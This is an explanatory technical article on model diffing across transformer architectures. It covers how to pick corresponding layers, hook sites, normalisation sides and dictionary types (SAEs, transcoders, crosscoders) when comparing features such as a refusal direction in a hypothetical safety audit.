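# Choosing corresponding layers and hook sites when comparing transformers of different design

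## What has to correspond before the features of two transformers can be compared?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar units called blocks, or layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations. Interpretability researchers try to break activations down into features, which are directions that represent something a person can recognise, such as Polish surnames or requests for copyrighted text. Comparing the features of two models to find out how the models differ is called model diffing.

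Comparing features across models is mainly useful for safety auditing. Benchmarks test only for risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, while comparing a new model with a trusted older one can direct attention to whatever is new. Most comparisons so far have been between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so every activation in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other.

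Models of different design have no such counterpart, and Lindsey and colleagues warned that researchers may not know which of their layers are analogous. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, ran the first comparison of this kind across architectures. In one of their two model pairs, they compared layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so every difference found in that pair is between those two layers. The layers produce vectors of different lengths (2,880 and 4,096 numbers), and nothing in either model marks them as a pair.

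### Where a researcher can read an activation

Many current models use what engineers call a pre-norm block. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write it in four steps:

```
a      = Attention(Norm(h))
h′     = h + a
m      = MLP(Norm(h′))
next h = h′ + m
```

Here h is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The block's two sublayers are attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Both affect h only by adding to it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding (the token's vector before the first block) and the outputs of all previous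 layers. Each block contributes a + m, the stream after the block minus the stream before it.

A hook site is a point in the forward pass, the computation from input to prediction, where a researcher reads or changes an activation. The four equations contain seven hook sites, and the right-hand column gives their older names in TransformerLens, a widely used library for this work.

| Symbol | Activation | Older TransformerLens name |
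|---|---|---|
| h | residual stream entering the block | hook_resid_pre |
| Norm(h) | normalised input to attention | ln1.hook_normalized |
| a | attention output | hook_attn_out |
| h′ | residual stream between the sublayers | hook_resid_mid |
| Norm(h′) | normalised input to the MLP | ln2.hook_normalized |
| m | MLP output | hook_mlp_out |
| next h | residual stream leaving the block | hook_resid_post |

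Hook names do not reliably identify sites. The newer naming scheme in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists attn.hook_out twice, once as the replacement for hook_resid_mid and once as the replacement for hook_attn_out. Those are h′ and a, which differ by h. Both have the same shape, so a shape check would not catch a mix-up, but comparing h′ − h with a would. Names differ even more across model families. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that the blocks sit under model.transformer.h in GPT-2 and under model.model.layers in LLaMA. A 2025 update to the library that most researchers load models from also changed the format in which Qwen and Llama layers return their activations, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp library gives the sites uniform names and tests them when a model loads.

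Layer numbering is another source of error. The safest convention is to count the blocks already passed, so that h_l is the residual stream after block l, with l running from 0 to L, the total number of blocks. h_0 is the embedding, block l turns h_(l−1) into h_l, and the model computes its prediction from h_L. Software follows this convention only in part. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states starts with the embedding output, so entry 20 is h_20. Lists of blocks usually start at zero, so the output of "block 20" is h_21. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, also counts layers from zero, so a dictionary for the residual stream at "layer 20" takes h_21 as input. A researcher who gives it entry 20 of the hidden states uses activations from one block too early.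 That error is 3% of the depth of a 32-block model and more than 5% of the depth of an 18-block model. If it affects only one of the two models, it also misaligns every pair of layers in the comparison.

### What the dictionaries learn

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. It has an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall and colleagues define as follows for an activation x:

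```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₀
```

The vector f(x) has far more entries than x, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each entry is one feature. Its value measures how strongly the feature is active on the token, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. The loss is the error in the copy x̂ plus a penalty of λ for every non-zero entry of f(x) (earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the entries instead). An SAE is trained only on x, so it describes only the site x comes from.

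A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. The trained transcoder approximates the MLP's computation with sparsely active features. Each feature has one vector at the MLP's input, which determines when it activates, and another at the MLP's output, which gives its effect. Comparing transcoders between models therefore requires matching both the MLP input and the MLP output.

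A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on several activations at once, from several layers or several models. For an activation x^A from model A and an activation x^B from model B, the form that Lindsey and colleagues introduced becomes:

```
f    = ReLU(W_enc^A x^A + W_enc^B x^B + b_enc)
x̂^A  = W_dec^A f + b_dec^A
x̂^B  = W_dec^B f + b_dec^B
loss = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)
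```

In a crosscoder, feature i has a single activation f_i but two directions, d_i^A and d_i^B, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, sort features by the ratio ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖). Features with a ratio near 0.5 are shared, while those near 1 or 0 are model-exclusive, meaning they help reconstruct one model's activations but contribute little to the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken found this separation less clean across architectures, where the 500 features leaning most towards Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average ratio of only 0.89. Their version of the crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at exactly zero.

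The crosscoder's loss has no term for whether x^A and x^B come from corresponding sites. If one model has already formed a concept at its site and the other forms it a few blocks later, the concept can therefore appear as a feature exclusive to the first model. Even with a good pairing, the other model may have the concept in some other form, because an exclusive feature, as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress, is a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model's activations.

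### The four choices

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor has found a feature for refusing requests at h_16 in model A, the baseline, and wants to know whether model B, the modified model, has it too. A has 32 dense pre-norm blocks, where every token passes through the same MLP in each block. B has 48 blocks and applies an extra normalisation to each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Some of B's blocks are mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, and its blocks use two different kinds of attention.

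A has 33 residual-stream sites and B has 49, which makes 1,617 possible pairs. Block 16 of A could be matched with block 16 of B, which has the same number of blocks before it, or with block 24 of B, which is also halfway through its model. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at equal relative depth map best onto each other in a shallow and a deep Qwen model. But B may form the feature at a different block from either of these.

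The auditor must also choose which kind of site to compare. The residual stream holds everything accumulated up to that point, a sublayer's output holds only what that sublayer adds, and a transcoder describes how an MLP turns its input into its output.

The hook sites also have to be on the same side of the normalisation. "The input of the MLP" can mean h′ or Norm(h′), and published dictionaries differ in the details. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) take their input after normalisation. Those in *Gemma Scope* (2024) do too, but with the normalisation's learned scaling factors folded into the MLP's weights, which changes the vector the transcoder receives. On the output side, McDougall and colleagues train their SAEs for MLP outputs after Gemma 3's extra normalisation. They train their SAEs for attention outputs before that normalisation and before the linear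 map that mixes the attention heads. In model B, "attention output" could therefore refer to at least three vectors: before the linear map, after it, and after the extra normalisation. Model A has only the first two.

The last choice is the token position. If A and B split text differently, the auditor has to pair positions by matching the text the tokens spell out, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did.

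### Three senses of correspondence

The statement "h_24 in B corresponds to h_16 in A" is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it depends on what "corresponds" means. It can mean that the two sites have the same position in the architecture, since both are the residual stream after a block halfway up the stack. Anyone can check this from the code without running either model. It can mean that the activations are similar, so that texts that lie close together at one site also lie close together at the other. Or it can mean that the sites have the same causal role, so that equivalent changes at the two sites alter the models' behaviour in the same way. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes much the same distinction between correlational and causal methods of comparing networks, and cites earlier work on how far a unit's activity can diverge from its effect on behaviour.

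In simple networks, similar activations and similar function provably do not imply each other. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, a network with weights GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ computes the same function, although its hidden activations may arrange the inputs quite differently. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activations but different outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses this in two-layer linear networks and supports the analysis with simulations of nonlinear ones. It also finds that networks that tolerate noise in their parameters are an exception, because they have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. If large trained transformers fall under that exception, similar activations are better evidence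 of a similar role than the general result suggests.

In stitching, a common test of functional similarity, researchers learn a map from one model's activations to the other's and check whether the second model still works on the mapped activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that functional similarity requires good maps in both directions. Inside model A, for example, blocks 17 to 24 are a perfect map from h_16 to h_24, so a one-way test with a flexible enough map would equate a site with every later site in the same network. Even successful stitching can mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that stitch together well although they use different visual cues to solve the same task.

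An audit needs correspondence in more than one of these senses. Training a crosscoder only requires that the two sites carry much the same information in linearly related form, but concluding that B has a refusal mechanism which A lacks requires causal evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken provide some causal evidence for the middle layers they compared. They took a direction for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, translated it into Qwen3-8B through the crosscoder's shared features, and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. This is good evidence that the two layers are comparable, but it doesn't show whether neighboring layers would have worked as well or better.

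*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) shows how much the choice of corresponding layer can depend on the alignment method. Its probing experiments pair a donor model with a receiver model and record, for each of seven alignment methods, the receiver layer at which a probe (a small classifier that detects a property from activations) scored best on validation data. With Llama-3.2-3B as donor and Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, the best layers for all seven methods fell between 16 and 19. With Llama-3.2-1B as donor and Qwen2.5-7B as receiver, they ranged from 2 to 21. Matching by relative depth led to layer 18, while centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how alike two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, led to layer 5. A probe may work almost equally well at several layers, so the spread probably exaggerates the disagreement. Even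 so, an auditor who relied on only one of these two methods would read Qwen near the bottom of the stack with CKA or well past the middle with relative depth.

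## Should the comparison use the residual stream, a sublayer's output or a transcoder?

How much a mistake about depth matters depends on the kind of site. An auditor who reads the residual stream one block too late still gets nearly everything the vector held a block earlier, but the MLP output one block later is a different vector altogether.

### What the residual stream holds

Written out term by term, the residual stream after block l is:

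```
h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)
```

In model A, h_16 is the sum of 33 terms: the embedding and two writes from each of 16 blocks. An SAE at that site receives only the sum. The refusal feature the auditor found there may come from the MLP of block 16 or the attention of block 4, and the dictionary looks the same in both cases. The feature does show that the information is present at that depth, in a form that later blocks can read.

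The auditor can recover the origin with one more step. An SAE's encoder is linear until it applies σ, so if w is the feature's row in W_enc, its input splits exactly into one number per write:

```
w·h_16 = w·h_0 + Σ (w·a_k + w·m_k)     for k = 1 … 16
```

One large term means that a single sublayer wrote the feature. Many small terms mean that the model built it up gradually.

Residual-stream features are also convenient for interventions, because a change to the stream reaches every later block. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the direction of one refusal feature to Qwen3-4B's residual stream while the model answered. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, refusals rose from 68.5% to 95% on unsafe prompts, but also from 3% to 52% on safe ones. Adding a random feature's direction instead cut refusals of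 unsafe prompts to 2%, so the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model by itself, but only the refusal feature increased refusals.

Because the residual stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward, dictionaries trained at neighbouring depths overlap heavily. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) cite earlier work in which SAEs on nearby residual-stream layers learned very similar features, while SAEs on nearby MLPs learned disjoint sets. McDougall and colleagues found the same overlap when they pooled features from SAEs at several layers to initialise a larger dictionary, as many of the pooled features represented more or less the same concept.

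### What a sublayer's output holds

An attention output or an MLP output is a single term of that sum, so it leaves out what was already in the residual stream. If block 9 writes the refusal feature and no later block modifies it, the feature is present in h_16 but absent from m_16. Sublayer outputs are therefore useful for finding where a model computes something, but poor for testing whether the model represents it.

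SAE reconstruction error also changes with token position, and it does so differently for attention and MLP outputs. *Gemma Scope* measured this in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. For attention outputs, the error rose over roughly the first 100 tokens, then stayed flat. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token, then fell slightly. *Gemma Scope* suggests this is because attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to use, while MLPs do much local processing, such as recognising short sequences of words. An auditor who tests only short prompts would see the attention SAEs at their most accurate and learn little about how they perform on long documents.

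### Where Gemma Scope 2 reads

A Gemma 3 block normalises the input and the output of each sublayer, and the dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues attach to it as follows:

```
z      = heads(Norm₁(h))         attention SAE reads z
h′     = h + Norm₂(W_O z)
x      = Norm₃(h′)               transcoder reads x
m      = Norm₄(MLP(x))           MLP SAE reads m
next h = h′ + m                  residual-stream SAE reads next h
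```

Here z is the concatenated outputs of all attention heads, and W_O is the linear map that mixes them and brings them to the stream's width. The MLP SAE reads exactly the vector that the block adds to the stream, so its feature directions can be compared directly with those of a residual-stream SAE. The attention SAE's directions can't be, because a direction v in z reaches the stream as W_O v, which Norm₂ then rescales, and the dimension of z depends on the number and size of the heads. However, the heads are still separate in z, so the auditor can split each feature by head to find out which heads supply it.

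Similar names make this difference easy to miss. McDougall and colleagues released these attention dictionaries in a folder called `attn_out`, but `hook_attn_out` in TransformerLens is the vector after W_O. He, Wang and colleagues also read attention after W_O in their Qwen3 dictionaries. Comparing the "attention output" features of Gemma 3 with those of Qwen3 would therefore mean comparing directions in two different kinds of space.

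### Transcoders and skip transcoders

A transcoder is the natural tool for tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an output, because it links an MLP's input to its output. McDougall and colleagues explain that the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear when attention patterns are held fixed, so a researcher can calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one.

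Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a plain transcoder represents that part inefficiently. For a token with k active features, the transcoder's output depends on its input through a matrix of rank k at most. Paulo and colleagues used values of k from 32 to 128, while the MLP's own linear map around a given input usually has a much higher rank. They therefore proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a learned matrix straight from input to output:

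```
f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x
```

W_skip models the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the features describe the rest. McDougall and colleagues give a second reason for the skip connection, cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. An MLP may then do little more than rotate or rescale an earlier block's output, which a linear map describes more faithfully than new features would. In their tests, the skip connection lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity.

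The dictionary leaves out whatever the skip matrix absorbs, so two models' MLPs can differ in their linear part without any feature showing it. The auditor should give both models the same kind of transcoder and compare the skip matrices as well as the features. McDougall and colleagues released their transcoders both with and without skip connections, so this check is possible for Gemma 3.

Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the stream after the MLP from the stream before it. The conversion is exact only if the transcoder reads h′. One that reads Norm(h′), as in Gemma Scope 2, would return Norm(h′) + m instead of h′ + m.

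### Reconstruction, interpretability and cost

Researchers usually measure reconstruction in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is a dictionary's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. The loss increase is how much worse the language model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the real activation.

Unexplained variance and increase in loss can rank sites differently. In *Gemma Scope*, the unexplained variance was roughly the same at all sites, but SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope* attributes this to a sublayer's output usually being a small fraction of the stream. If an MLP output is a tenth as long as the stream and a dictionary misses 20% of its variance, the error is 0.2% of the stream's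 squared length. A dictionary that missed 20% of the stream itself would produce an error a hundred times as large by that measure.

Other model families do not follow this pattern. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, in two sizes for the residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoder of each of the 32 blocks. Residual-stream SAEs generally did best on sparsity, explained variance and loss. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, He, Wang and colleagues found that attention SAEs recovered the model's performance worst, and in the middle layers of the 4B model the MLP SAEs explained notably less variance than the others. Gemma's extra normalisation, the different attention site and differences in training may account for some of the disagreement.

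The same site may not be equally easy to reconstruct in A and B. If B's dictionary is worse, it will miss some of B's features, and a feature it missed looks just like a feature that B lacks. Any list of model-exclusive features should therefore include both models' reconstruction scores.

Most of the evidence on interpretability comes from comparisons of transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and then use it to judge new examples. In the fuzzing test, the model had to classify whether the feature was active on the highlighted tokens in a text. The results below are for dictionaries with 32 active features per token.

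| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing accuracy | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE on MLP output | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE on MLP output | 77.2% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | skip transcoder | 85.7% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE on MLP output | 80.5% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | skip transcoder | 84.6% | 0.53% |

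In Pythia-160M, the transcoder improves interpretability and the skip connection improves reconstruction. This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did better than MLP-output SAEs in GPT-2 Small, while *Gemma Scope* reports that transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma transcoders had no skip connection, and neither did the Pythia transcoder that did slightly worse than an SAE. *Gemma Scope* lists other possible causes, including Gemma's gated MLPs, training details and errors in one of the implementations.

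A more interpretable feature isn't necessarily one that the model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this on a five-layer model in which the vectors that make up each MLP output are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 are active on any token, so its output is a sum of at most 8 of these vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder of matching size and sparsity on one layer, then found the learned direction closest to each known vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

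The SAE should have had the easier task, since its input is the vector it has to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its failure to being able to reproduce the outputs with directions that are geometrically convenient but have little to do with the MLP's own parts, while a transcoder must also predict when each part is active. The transcoder probably benefited from having nearly the same form as the model's MLP, but it still outperformed the SAE when they changed its sparsity rule so that the forms no longer matched. If large models behave the same way, SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of A and B may decompose the same computation differently, creating apparent differences that don't exist between the models.

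None of these experiments shows that transcoders are better than the residual stream for comparing models. Paulo and colleagues do recommend transcoders for anyone training several dictionaries on one model, because neighbouring residual-stream SAEs repeat each other. However, they could not run the standard tests for unlearning and concept erasure on transcoders, because those tests need a dictionary that contains all the information in the stream at a given position.

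Training a dictionary on the residual stream takes less storage than training a transcoder. According to *Gemma Scope*, storing the activations of one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes. A transcoder needs two sites, so it needs about twice that. Researchers can avoid the storage by generating activations during training, as He, Shu and colleagues did. They write that a single GPU is then enough to train dictionaries on an 8-billion-parameter model, but anyone who trains dictionaries of several sizes at the same site has to generate the same activations again. Residual-stream dictionaries are also the easiest to find ready-made. In *Gemma Scope*, the dictionaries for the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model cover only the residual stream, and He, Wang and colleagues note that the same is true of Qwen-Scope, a collection for Qwen3.

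### One increment in A, two half-steps in B

The Qwen result of Csordás and colleagues suggests that a deeper model may spread much the same computation evenly over more blocks. If model B does this over its 48 blocks, each of A's 32 blocks corresponds to one and a half blocks of B, and most of A's increments have no single counterpart.

Suppose that a linear map has already put both models' activations into the same coordinates, and that d is the direction for refusing a request. When a request is harmful, A writes 4d in one MLP and B writes it in two equal half-steps:

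```
A, block 10:   m = 4d     stream along d:  0 → 4
B, block 15:   m = 2d     stream along d:  0 → 2
B, block 16:   m = 2d     stream along d:  2 → 4
```

An MLP-output feature with an activation threshold of 3 would fire in A but never in B, so the auditor would list refusal as exclusive to A. In the residual stream, the same feature fires in both models, at h_10 in A and at h_16 in B. In B, it also fires at every later site until some block overwrites it.

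A crosscoder trained on the two MLP outputs together could cope with this split, because it can make a feature's direction in one model half as long as in the other. It can't cope when the two half-steps do different work. Suppose that block 15 of B reacts to any mention of weapons and block 16 corrects it where the question turns out to be about history:

| Prompt | A, block 10 | B, block 15 | B, block 16 | Stream afterwards, both models |
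|---|---|---|---|---|
| how to build a bomb | 4d | 4d | 0 | 4d |
| the history of gunpowder | 0 | 4d | −4d | 0 |
| a recipe for soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Block 15 gives the same output for the first and second prompts, and block 16 gives the same output for the first and third, but A's increment differs in both cases. So no linear map from either block's output alone can reproduce A's increment, but the sum of the two outputs equals it exactly. The residual stream contains that sum from h_16 onwards.

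Reading the residual stream at the wrong site can still mislead an auditor. At h_15, for example, B appears to be about to refuse a history question. But the residual stream has a correct site, and a long run of later sites is nearly as good, whereas no single MLP output in B would have been correct.

The auditor can make the increment comparable by summing B's writes over a span of blocks, which is the same as subtracting one residual-stream activation from another. The auditor would then compare h_16 − h_14 in B with h_10 − h_9 in A. This difference includes both the attention and MLP writes in those blocks, and the auditor must also match the residual stream at both ends of the span. A transcoder has the same requirement at its input and output, and it covers only one MLP, so a split computation is at least as much of a problem for it.

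Researchers have so far described such splitting mainly within single models. He, Shu and colleagues conjecture that residual-stream SAEs did best in Llama because of cross-layer superposition, in which each component's output may be only a small part of certain features, adding noise to a dictionary trained on that output alone. This partly supports the argument, but how often increments mismatch between two models of different depth is still inferred.

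The strongest objection to the residual stream is that its tolerance to the choice of layer hides real differences. A comparison that gives the same answer at h_16, h_17 and h_18 won't show that B computes its refusals two blocks later than A, or that B detects keywords where A uses context. A dictionary trained on squared error can also miss a small new write, because reconstructing the stream's older, larger components reduces the error more. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a way to reduce this second problem by removing the linearly predictable part of the stream before training the SAE. On Pythia-1.4B, this gave less redundant dictionaries that reconstructed the original activations less well, but the model's predictions recovered better when reconstructions replaced several layers at once. However, the remainder is close to an increment, so split computations could again cause false differences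 between models.

For the audit of A and B, it makes sense to start by checking the residual stream to establish whether B has the refusal feature. The auditor can then use the dot products above to find the sublayers that write the feature in each model, and train transcoders only for those sublayers.

| Site | What must match | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One point in each model, after both have finished writing the feature | To ask whether the other model has a feature, to steer or erase it, and for a first pass over models of different depth |
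| Attention output | Blocks that bring in the same information, and the same side of W_O and of any output normalisation | To find which heads or earlier tokens supply a feature |
| MLP output | Blocks that make the same write, on the same side of any output normalisation | To ask what one MLP adds, mainly in models with the same number of blocks |
| Transcoder | The MLP's input and its output, with the same choice about skip connections | To compare how two models compute a feature that both are known to have |
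| Difference between two points in the stream | Both ends of the span in each model | To compare a write that one model spreads over several blocks |

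## How do normalisation and block wiring change what a hook records?

Pre-norm blocks, such as those in model A, add each sublayer's output to the residual stream unchanged. Other designs change the output before adding it, rescale the stream, or have no stream between attention and the MLP. Two hooks with the same name can therefore record activations that play different roles.

Many of these differences depend on where the designers put the normalisation. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square (rms) of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

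```
Norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)        ⊙ = entry by entry
```

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias.

### Five block designs

```
Pre-norm (Llama, Qwen)             h′     = h + Attention(Norm(h))
                                   next h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Post-norm (original transformer)   h′     = Norm(h + Attention(h))
                                   next h = Norm(h′ + MLP(h′))

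Both sides (Gemma 2 and 3)         h′     = h + Norm(Attention(Norm(h)))
                                   next h = h′ + Norm(MLP(Norm(h′)))

Output only (OLMo 2)               h′     = h + Norm(Attention(h))
                                   next h = h′ + Norm(MLP(h′))

Parallel (GPT-J, Pythia)           next h = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))
```

A post-norm block adds the sublayer's raw output to the residual stream, and the normalisation then rescales the whole sum, including everything that earlier blocks wrote. The stream is therefore no longer a plain sum of sublayer outputs, so an auditor who uses dot products to trace a feature back to its sublayers must first multiply each output by all the scale factors that later normalisations applied to it. Each sublayer takes the stream directly as input, so there is no separate normalised input.

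With normalisation on both sides, as in model B, the stream is again a plain sum, but of normalised outputs. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) places each of these outputs on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned parameters. An MLP in B can therefore produce an output with no component along the refusal direction, but unlike an MLP in A, it can't produce an output of zero.

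OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the outputs of attention and the MLP. Its developers moved the normalisation there from the inputs because this made training more stable (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The sites Norm(h) and Norm(h′) therefore do not exist, and the MLP's input is h′ itself. This means a skip transcoder can be converted exactly into a residual stream transcoder, provided that it predicts the normalised MLP output.

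In a parallel block, attention and the MLP both start from the block's input, h, so there is no intermediate stream h′ between them. GPT-J gives both sublayers the same normalised vector, while Pythia normalises h separately for each. An auditor can still add the attention output a to h, but no part of the model receives h + a. If the baseline is sequential, its h′ has no counterpart in the parallel model, so the comparison has to use the residual stream at block boundaries.

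Parallel wiring also affects the choice of depth. Suppose attention copies the name of a chemical from earlier in the text and an MLP then classifies the chemical as dangerous. A sequential model can do both in one block, but a parallel model needs two because its MLP can't use the output of attention from the same block. 32 sequential blocks therefore allow a chain of 64 sublayers, each using the result of the one before, while 32 parallel blocks allow a chain of only 32.

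The names of these designs are unreliable, so the equations or the code are a safer guide. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls OLMo 2 a post-norm model, although a footnote explains that OLMo 2 normalises before the addition, whereas the original transformer normalises after it. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Peri-LN" for designs that normalise both the input and output of each sublayer, and counts OLMo 2 as an example, although OLMo 2 does not normalise the inputs.

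### Hook the vector that is added to the stream

For sublayer outputs, the default should be to hook the vector that the block adds to the stream. In A that is the raw output, and in B it is the output after the extra normalisation. A two-dimensional example with all gains equal to 1 shows what goes wrong otherwise:

| Token | B's raw MLP output | Vector added to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| first | (6, 8) | (0.85, 1.13) |
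| second | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.85, 1.13) |

A dictionary trained on B's raw output would have features ten times as active on the first token as on the second, even though B's later blocks receive the same write for both tokens. Nothing in A removes the difference in length, so a tenfold difference in the raw output carries through to the write.

There are good reasons to break this rule. One is to split a feature by attention head, which has to happen before W_O. The auditor can then carry each head's part forward to the stream. If r is the rms of the complete attention output on a token, head i contributes:

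```
γ ⊙ (W_O,i z_i) / r
```

Here z_i is the head's output and W_O,i is the part of W_O that applies to it. These contributions add up exactly to B's write if every head uses the same r. Normalising each head's part by its own rms would give a wrong total.

Another reason to record the raw MLP output is to study the MLP's neurons, because their outputs add up to the raw output and not the normalised one. In a post-norm model, the vector added to the stream is on a different scale from the stream that leaves the block, so the two can't be compared directly. An MLP output m contributes γ ⊙ m / rms(h′ + m) to the stream that leaves the block.

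### Why equal distances mean different things

In pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, while the norms of the sublayers' outputs grew more slowly. As a result, each block's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers.

The placement of normalisation strongly affects how the variance of the residual stream grows with depth. Kim and colleagues measured this variance in 1.5-billion-parameter models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. It stayed roughly constant in the post-norm model. In the pre-norm model, it rose about linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterwards. It grew far more moderately in the model with normalisation on both sides of each sublayer.

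The stream grows moderately because of how its writes add together. If each write has length c, then k writes have a combined length of about c√k when their directions are unrelated and at most ck when they all point the same way. B makes 96 writes, so its stream ends up between about 10 and 96 times as long as one write, plus the embedding. Learned gains change c from block to block, but the stream's length still has a limit, whereas the architecture of a pre-norm model sets no such limit.

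A raw distance of 5 can turn a vector of length 20 by 14 degrees, but a vector of length 200 by only 1.4 degrees. Both A and B normalise the stream before each sublayer, so the sublayer responds to the vector's direction. The same threshold on raw distance would therefore be far stricter at one site than at the other. In OLMo 2, the sublayers receive the stream without normalising it, so the vector's length can also affect what they compute.

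A crosscoder is especially sensitive to scale. If B's activations are ten times as long as A's, the same relative error in B adds a hundred times as much to the loss, so training mostly reduces B's error. The difference in scale also distorts the score for model-exclusive features. A perfectly shared feature would have directions of length 1 in A and 10 in B, giving a ratio of 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09, so the auditor would mistake it for a feature exclusive to B.

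The usual remedy is to multiply all activations at a site by one number, chosen so that typical lengths match. This preserves every angle and relative distance within the site. Normalising each token separately also discards differences in length between tokens. For A and B, that is reasonable for studying what the next sublayer receives, but poor for studying how strongly later writes can change the stream, because a write of the same size turns a long vector less than a short one.

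Normalisation may also affect how much it matters if the auditor chooses the wrong layer. In 400-million-parameter models, Kim and colleagues found that activations were more redundant across layers in a trained pre-norm model than in one with normalisation on both sides. If that holds for larger models, the auditor can be less precise about depth in A than in B.

### Tokens with very large norms

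Matching the average scale does not correct for the few tokens whose activations are far larger than the rest. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these "massive activations" act as fixed biases and persist across the layers of pre-norm models because the residual stream carries them forward.

Consider a batch of 1,000 tokens in which one is a hundred times as long as the others:

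| | 999 ordinary tokens | 1 outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each activation | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total squared length | 99,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that the dictionary misses | 10% | 1% |
| Total squared error | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The outlier accounts for half of the mean squared error, although the dictionary reconstructs it much better than the other tokens. Halving the outlier's error would improve the loss as much as halving the error on all 999 other tokens. The overall score is also misleading, because the dictionary misses only 1.8% of the total squared length but 10% of the squared length of nearly every token the auditor cares about.

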